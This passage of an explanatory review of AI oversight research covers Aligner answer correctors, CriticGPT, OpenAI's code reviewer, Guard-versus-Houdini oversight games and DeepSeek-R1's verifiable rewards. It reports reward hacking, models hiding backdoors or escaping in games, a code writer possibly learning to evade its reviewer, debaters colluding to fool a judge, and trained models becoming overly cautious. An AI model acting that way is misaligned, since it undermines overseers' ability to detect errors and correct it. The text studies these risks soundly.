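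The abstract also reports that Aligner-7B improves "helpfulness" by an average of 68.9%. This figure matches the average of the scores for empathy in emotional conversations (82.5%) and for a task based on dialogue summaries (55.2%). On BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the two question sets where judges rated helpfulness itself, the scores were 27.6% and 16.1%, an average of 21.9%. Most questions in both sets invite harmful answers, so the 21.9% average does not measure helpfulness on everyday requests either.

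### Results on eleven upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained each corrector once and applied it to eleven upstream models. The scores below are for Aligner-7B with six of those models, in per cent. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Upstream model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5 | +26.9 | −1.2 |
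| GPT-3.5 | +8.9 | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | +63.9 | +36.2 | +2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6 | +58.9 | +11.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | +25.0 | +44.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −0.7 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Average of all eleven | +21.9 | +23.8 | +4.0 |

Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained a lot. Llama2-70B-Chat had already gone through RLHF, and it gained little on these two measures. Some of Claude 2's large gain may come from longer answers, because correction more than tripled their average length. But length cannot explain all the results, since correction made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers about a quarter shorter.

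In a separate double-blind test of the 2-billion-parameter corrector, people gave scores similar to GPT-4's, so the results don't just reflect GPT-4's taste. For its corrections of GPT-4's answers, the harmlessness score was +25.4% according to people and +29.2% according to GPT-4. The same corrector also raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, from 55.0% to 58.3%.

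The benefit is much smaller where an answer has to be true. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the three sizes of corrector lowered GPT-4's results by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2%. The largest drop is a net loss of only about ten of the 817 questions. The direction is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives +0.9% where the main table gives −0.5%. On mathematics, Aligner-7B improved GPT-4 by 0.11% and Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.8%. A small corrector can probably supply facts and steps that a weak model lacks, but rarely ones that GPT-4 lacks.

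GPT-4 also improved its answers without a second model when Ji and colleagues prompted it to criticize and revise them. Helpfulness rose by 26.6%, more than with Aligner-7B, but harmlessness rose by only 15.3%, less than with Aligner-7B.

### Corrected answers as training labels

In these tests, Aligner corrected answers without changing the upstream model. The team also used the corrected answers as labels for further training, which they call weak-to-strong correction. They compare it to standing on the shoulders of giants, because the supervisor starts from the stronger model's work. For example, a strong model might write a proof with nineteen sound steps and one mistake. A weak model writing its own proof might get only half the steps right, but to correct the strong model's proof, it has to find and fix the mistake without changing the other steps.

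Ji and colleagues trained on the corrected answers in three ways. With SFT, the model learns to reproduce the corrected answer. With RLHF, each corrected answer counts as preferred in a comparison with the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is:

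loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ and β have the same roles as in InstructGPT's training.

The formula follows from the RLHF objective. If training maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref, the best model π gives each answer y to a question x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives a reward of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. This term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, so the language model acts as its own reward model.

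With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693, because the two models are identical and both ratios are 1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if training cuts the rejected answer's probability to a quarter and leaves the preferred answer's unchanged, so DPO can reduce the loss without making the preferred answer more likely.

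These are the scores of the trained models against the same models before this training, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, in per cent:

| Model trained | Corrector | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4 | +59.6 |
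| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Harmlessness improved every time, but helpfulness improved reliably only with SFT. A score of −51.3% means that, if there were no ties, judges found the trained model less helpful in about 76% of comparisons.

Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to cautious answers that contain less information, and note that safety is easier to improve because a model can refuse to answer. SFT probably does better because it trains the model to reproduce the corrected answer, which is helpful as well as cautious. RLHF and DPO instead train on the difference between two answers. If the corrected answers differ from the originals mainly in being safer, training can keep making the model more cautious, even beyond the corrected answers. This would resemble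 the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. However, the experiment did not test for it, and RLHF did make the 13-billion-parameter model more helpful.

In another experiment, the team put Alpaca2-7B through three rounds of training and used a newly trained Aligner to create the comparisons for each round. Helpfulness and safety both improved, whereas the usual procedure with the original comparisons improved only helpfulness.

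### Whether a weak model corrected a strong one

The weak-to-strong correction experiment is weaker evidence than its name implies. GPT-4 was the largest source of Aligner's training corrections, so the small model's own corrections partly reflected what it had learned from a much stronger model. Nobody could get such training data for a model better than every available supervisor. A corrector trained only on the human annotators' corrections would have been a fairer test.

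The questions also came from Aligner's own training set. When Aligner labelled them for the upstream model, it may have partly reproduced corrections that GPT-4 or a person had written for the same questions.

Another problem is whose answers Aligner corrected. Ji and colleagues describe a weak model that improves the strong model's own answers, but according to the note under their table of results, Alpaca-7B wrote all the original answers. If so, only Alpaca-7B learned from corrections of its own answers, and it was no larger than its corrector. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were larger than their correctors, but they learned from corrections of a smaller model's answers. None of the seven results would then come from a small model correcting a larger one's own answers, which was the point of the comparison with giants.

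The team also did not train the same models on labels that a small model had written from scratch. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot show that correction is better than OpenAI's approach. The experiment had no strong ceiling either, so nobody can calculate a PGR for the method.

As a judge, GPT-4 could also have favoured a corrector trained on GPT-4's edits. The double-blind test reduces this concern for Aligner's direct corrections, but it did not cover the models trained on corrected labels.

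The direct corrections of GPT-4's answers are better evidence for the basic idea, because there a much smaller model edited a stronger model's own work, and judges preferred the result more often than not. The edits made the answers more cautious and better presented, but hardly more accurate.

### What happens as the upstream model grows

In an earlier project, *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 250 million parameters to correct Google's large language model PaLM on tasks with reference answers. The corrector received the original input and five candidate answers from PaLM. It learned from the dataset's reference answers rather than from another model's edits. It could choose a candidate, combine several or make its own changes.

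The team trained the corrector on candidates from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, then applied it to other sizes without retraining. These are the results for correcting grammar, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes wrong corrections more than missed ones:

| PaLM's size | PaLM alone | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 48.62 | 61.89 |
| 62 billion | 59.92 | 62.47 |
| 540 billion | 65.37 | 65.16 |

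The gain fell from 13 points with the smallest PaLM to less than 3, and then to a slight loss with the largest. The same small model scored 59.38 when the team trained it to correct grammar without seeing PaLM's candidates, so most of the gain with the smallest PaLM probably came from the corrector's own skill. With the largest, the corrector's harmful changes roughly cancelled out its helpful ones. Retraining the corrector on the largest model's candidates might have helped, but better labels would not have, because the labels were already correct.

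A poor original can even hurt the final answer. In summarizing news articles in one sentence, the corrector did slightly worse than the same small model trained to write the summaries itself. Vernikos and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of PaLM's candidate summaries.

Correction reduced the number of labels needed. With 1,000 examples, the corrector beat the small model working alone by 15 points on grammar. Both were still worse than PaLM, and the corrector needed about 10,000 examples to match it. A developer with few labels might therefore do better to use the large model's answers uncorrected.

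### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner has to wait for a complete answer. If the upstream model makes a mistake in the second step of a calculation, the small model has to redo everything that follows. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, tried to avoid this by correcting each sentence before the upstream model writes the next:

1. The upstream model writes one sentence.
2. The corrector receives the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, which it copies or rewrites.
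3. The upstream model continues from the corrected text.

The loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the prompt also includes the answer so far. The small model now has to fix only one step, and the stronger model does the rest of the reasoning. Users see the first words about ten times sooner than with Aligner.

Stream Aligner worked fairly well on the three easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5%. A corrector with 70 billion parameters, as large as the upstream model, raised it by 3.6% after 15 rounds of correction. When the team reran the original Aligner method on the same task, it needed a 70-billion-parameter corrector to match a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner.

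This is stronger evidence than the chat results that a small model can help a larger one, because correctness does not depend on a judge's preferences. But GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the sentence corrections used in training, so the small model again depended on models at least as large as the one it corrected.

The headline results for chat are less convincing. A 2-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, using Aligner's formula for the score. Both figures come from round 7, where a round is one cycle of writing and correcting:

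| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (%) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness (%) | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

Harmlessness was negative in six of the seven earlier rounds and was never as high again. A developer who had fixed the number of rounds in advance would probably have got a worse result. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, which is a reason not to rely on the best round.

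Lou and colleagues compare these figures with 21.3% and 7.2% for the original Aligner, which are identical to those Ji and colleagues had published for their 2-billion-parameter corrector on HarmfulQA. Lou and colleagues took their own test questions from a different dataset, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same questions.

### An outside test and related methods

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM Research later tested the published Aligner-7B in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025). They applied it to three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Based on scores from a panel of three reward models, the corrected answers had a plain win rate of 92.9% on BeaverTails and 79.4% on TruthfulQA. If there were no ties, 92.9% would be about +86% by Ji and colleagues' formula.

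Correction also made the models safer when users asked for something forbidden. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible), their average scores fell from 0.31–0.45 to 0.03–0.08.

These results confirm that Aligner can repair the answers of untrained models, but not that correction requires a model trained for the task. When the IBM team prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, to do the correcting, it won 93.9% of comparisons on BeaverTails and 75.3% on TruthfulQA. The panel's judges agreed with each other only moderately.

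Azmat and colleagues also measured how selectively Aligner edits, flagging an answer if the rewritten version was not similar enough to the original. Their figures for BeaverTails imply that Aligner substantially rewrote about 85% of the harmful answers and 31% of the harmless ones. On XSTest, a set designed to catch excessive caution, the shares were about 90% and 22%. Some of the harmless answers may have needed rewriting to make them more helpful, but the warm-up on copying clearly did not teach Aligner to leave all harmless answers alone.

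*Pref-Aligner*, a method from *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), also rewrites answers, but it prompts a second copy of the same model instead of using a small one. The second copy adapts the answer to the user's stated preferences, or returns it unchanged if none of them is relevant.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes rewriting the bad advice in a fine-tuning dataset instead of removing it. An AI judge scored how bad the advice was, and the average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7 on one set of rewrites. The corrected answers become labels, as in Aligner's weak-to-strong experiment. The correction happens once, before training, so a developer can inspect the labels and does not have to run a second model for every user.

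## CriticGPT: a model that helps people find errors

A critic lists the faults it finds in an answer so that a person can decide which are real, whereas Aligner replaces the answer with its own version, which nobody checks. Criticism helps when confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as it often is. Someone who would miss a wrong date on page 40 of a report can confirm the error in a minute once a critic points it out.

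OpenAI developed critics mainly to improve the human comparisons used in RLHF, because labellers miss a larger share of a model's mistakes as the model gets better.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They used ordinary SFT on examples that labellers wrote. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

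The team then asked labellers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Labellers who first saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. They found at least one fault in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without the critiques.

Labellers who see a list of complaints might accept bad ones. To test for this, the team had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. Labellers found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lower the labellers' standards. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws, on a task that takes only about ten minutes.

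Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though labellers found fewer faults in those summaries.

### Faults that a model detects but does not state

A critic is less useful if it can tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues looked for this gap by also training their models to give a yes/no judgement of whether an answer contains a flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers:

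- keep the answer that the model's yes/no judgement favours
- have the model criticize both, have a person rate how serious each criticism is, and keep the answer with the less serious one

For summaries, the yes/no judgement chose better answers than the critiques did, even though the critiques had the slight advantage of being checked by a person. This is fairly strong evidence that the models detected problems they did not put into words. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) adds that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. On two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering sets of reading questions, the critiques did better than the yes/no judgement.

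Some of the gap may come from stylistic cues rather than hidden knowledge of particular faults. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor, and guess that the answer is flawed. A person could not do much with such a guess, because it gives them nothing to check.

### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applies the idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a programming request and a model's answer, then writes comments attached to quoted lines of the code.

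One request was for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT warned that files in a folder with a similar name could pass this check. A file in "/safedir_old", for example, would pass.

Training a critic with RLHF requires people to compare critiques, which is hard when they do not know what is wrong with the code. OpenAI's solution was to have contractors put the bugs in themselves:

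1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the step made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The same contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each critique catches the inserted bug, whether it omits anything serious and whether it contains invented bugs or trivial complaints, then give an overall score.
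4. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the overall scores, then uses reinforcement learning to train the critic against it, as with InstructGPT.

The contractor knows that one bug is real because they inserted it, but they cannot be as sure about a critique's other comments, which may describe real bugs they had not noticed.

The inserted bugs seem to have mattered a great deal. Critics trained only on comparisons on unaltered code did much worse, although the team used GPT-4 as the judge. McAleese and colleagues suspect that labellers agreed less often without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse.

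The paper also compares better labels with greater scale. A simple extrapolation suggests that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. The test favours CriticGPT, because the bugs came from the same process as most of its training data, but 30 times is still a large margin.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs. Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught more than the human reviewers did.

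The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on a typical task and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library. The team adds that some people could surely do better than the models, so the result applies to the contractors OpenAI used rather than to the best programmers.

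The natural bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a labeller had already caught. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on these bugs, partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. (The research paper's abstract instead gives 63% as the preference over human critiques.) The figure measures trainers' preferences rather than the share of bugs CriticGPT found, since a critique can win a comparison by being clearer or shorter.

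Inserted bugs differ from the mistakes models make, and the natural set excludes every mistake that labellers overlooked, so neither set quite matches the errors a critic is meant to find. The team came closer in another experiment, where they ran CriticGPT on many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reread the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

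CriticGPT therefore probably found many errors that a second reader would have missed. But nobody knew the correct ratings, and some people may have lowered a score because they believed a false criticism.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs and also contain more false ones. OpenAI could adjust this balance after training. A program generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of:

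reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose a short critique has a score of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one has a score of 0.4 and quotes five. With λ = 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With λ = 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. In the standard setting, CriticGPT quoted about four passages on average.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. The best balance depends partly on how common bugs are, and their main tests used only code with a known bug. If 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic catches 8 of these but also falsely flags 20 of the other 90, only 8 of its 28 warnings, or 29%, are correct. If 50 of the 100 programs had bugs, about 78% of the same critic's warnings would be correct.

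A person can remove some of the false alarms. In the team's experiments, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than people's own. Reviewers preferred them to unassisted human critiques more than 60% of the time.

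The team did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted labels writes better code, because they considered the separate RLHF runs needed, with and without the critic, too expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. Labellers who read the same critic's comments may all miss the errors it misses, so a critic could reduce the number of label errors while making the remaining ones more systematic.

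### OpenAI's code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a model to review every pull request in its internal repositories, according to the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Maja Trębacz (2025), an OpenAI engineer who had worked on CriticGPT. A pull request is a proposed code change, which other engineers normally read before accepting.

In a post with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explained that CriticGPT saw one short piece of code at a time, whereas the newer reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

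The team deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because they expected engineers to ignore a tool that raised too many false alarms. In their account, the value of a comment is:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the loss it prevents if it is correct, V is the effort of checking it and F is the further harm from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if P is above 0.375. For a bug that would waste 15 minutes, P has to be above about 0.86.

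When a reviewer grades a model's code during training, false alarms don't waste engineers' time, so OpenAI prefers automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. But a model may learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy such checks, which is one reason the team trains the reviewer for engineers as a separate task.

Over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. This says something about whether developers find the comments useful, but it does not measure accuracy:

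- It covers only comments that someone reacted to, and people may not react to a typical selection.
- The developer can be wrong. Trębacz described initially dismissing comments on her own code, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. A developer can equally approve of a plausible warning that is false. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, and they also found it hard to judge code they had not written.
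- It leaves out the bugs that the reviewer missed. A reviewer that makes ten correct comments and misses forty bugs could get only positive reactions.

A stricter measure is how often the author changes the code after a comment, which was 52.7% of the time. This still doesn't measure accuracy, since an author may decide that a real problem is not worth fixing, or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer.

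OpenAI's reviewer is part of Codex, the model that also writes much of the code. The reviewer may therefore miss the same errors as the writer, and the writer could learn to avoid what the reviewer detects. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code. That may be right, but the lower rate could also mean that more of its comments on that code were wrong.

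In a separate test on known bugs, the team gave the reviewer less computing power for each review. Its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. Even so, it found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports the assumption that checking work takes less computation than producing it. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so, like CriticGPT's natural set, it leaves out bugs that people missed.

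Trębacz said engineers were already starting to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. OpenAI reports that accepted changes now need fewer bug fixes later, which suggests this reliance has not yet cancelled out the benefit.

### Oversight as a game

OpenAI's reviewer is as capable as the model it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens when the supervisor is weaker. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. The Guard's probability of winning is:

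p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give p = 0.5. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, p = 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may depend strongly or weakly on a model's general ability. The team used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. They assume that a model needs a minimum general ability to play at all, that its skill then rises linearly with general ability, and that it eventually levels off. The slope of the line is the number of points of skill gained per point of general ability. Ideally, the slope is steep for Guards and shallow for Houdinis, so that oversight gets easier as both improve.

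The team also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that the Guard's and Houdini's skills both rise point for point with general ability, and that a Guard is 400 points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability. Against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the total falls to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the Guard has no initial advantage, nesting lowers the chance of success from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

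These are the team's estimates for four games when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number of steps:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0 |
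| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 |

A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so debate's success rate of 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, even though it looks far better than the other games' rates.

The estimates also depend on several strong assumptions. All the models must lie on the fitted lines, without levelling off, and the steps must be independent. The models cheated because a prompt told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. Debate also requires the two sides to oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge.

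The separate debates gave a more hopeful result on one set of questions, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions were equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the trend may not continue on questions that no judge can answer alone.

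Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the most like a critic's job. In the matches actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% estimate seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond those results. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. This is mildly encouraging for code review, although people would have found many of them obvious.

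### Confirmation bias in assisted judges

Knowing the model's answer can distort how a human judge reads the evidence. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the model's 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but the people who had read them were right more often on the questions the model got wrong.

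In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help.

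Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This included those paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms three true details in a wrong answer may then trust its conclusion.

That explanation is plausible, but the study does not isolate it. Both randomized groups saw the model's answer before researching the questions. Only ten other people did the research without seeing the answer, and they were also right 73% of the time, so seeing it did not clearly reduce accuracy on average. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

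The team also re-examined the 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On its exam questions, assisted people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants succeeded by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This works only while people know things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The review's studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

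Later work suggests that the form of the help matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI assistance to report illegal online content. The AI's mistakes made them less accurate, especially when its answer was nearly right. They lost less accuracy with "evaluative" assistance, which generally presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This fits the benefit Recchia and colleagues saw from showing both sides. But when the AI was right, people decided more slowly with evaluative assistance, so using it would take more of labellers' time.

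Language models that act as judges may make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by models that checked whether work complied with a set of rules, with the evidence of any error always visible. Elaborate accounts of how the work had been done made some judges confidently reject correct work, but did not make the judges miss more errors. A developer who uses a model as a judge should therefore measure how much correct work it rejects separately from how many errors it misses, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

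## DeepSeek-R1: automatic checks in place of labellers

OpenAI's critic models help people judge answers, but a person still spends time on each one. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can grade an attempt almost instantly by comparing the two. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes two large models, R1-Zero and R1, that learned to reason mostly from automatic checks of their final answers.

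Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier takes over the labeller's job, and it can make mistakes too.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each training step then had three parts:

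1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The prompt told it to write out its reasoning before its final answer.
2. A rule-based verifier graded the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming, it ran the code against tests. Answers also earned a reward for using the required format.
3. Training made the answers that scored above the average for their question more probable, and the others less probable.

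Over 10,400 steps, this amounts to about 5.3 million graded answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, which a learned reward model scored. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that long training against them leads to reward hacking, as the earlier work on over-optimization suggests.

People still did much of the work in advance by writing questions and reference answers. DeepSeek lists 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

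The verifier also does not check the reasoning. The science questions are multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. If the goal is sound reasoning rather than a correct final answer, these correct guesses are false positives.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the G answers in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

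A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, leaving aside the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26. A right answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when right answers are rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

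Training then maximizes the average over the group of:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. D_KL estimates how far the model has drifted from a reference model, much like the penalty in InstructGPT's training. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point.

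PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, normally trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is difficult when the first model may reverse its conclusion a thousand words later. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is probably that it is simpler and needs less computation.

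### The gains, and what rules could not teach

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not rewarded these words, but answers in which the model rechecked its work were presumably right more often.

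The starting figure of 15.6% makes the gain look larger than it was, because a model that has only been pretrained is bad at following instructions. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat version of the same model, scored 39.2%. The base model's pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened reasoning patterns the model already had to some extent.

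R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of readable examples, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had edited from R1-Zero's reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning answers that the model from stage 2 had written and that a rule or DeepSeek-V3 had judged correct.
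4. Reinforcement learning with rules for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of stage 4, since longer use led to reward hacking. These are the results, in per cent:

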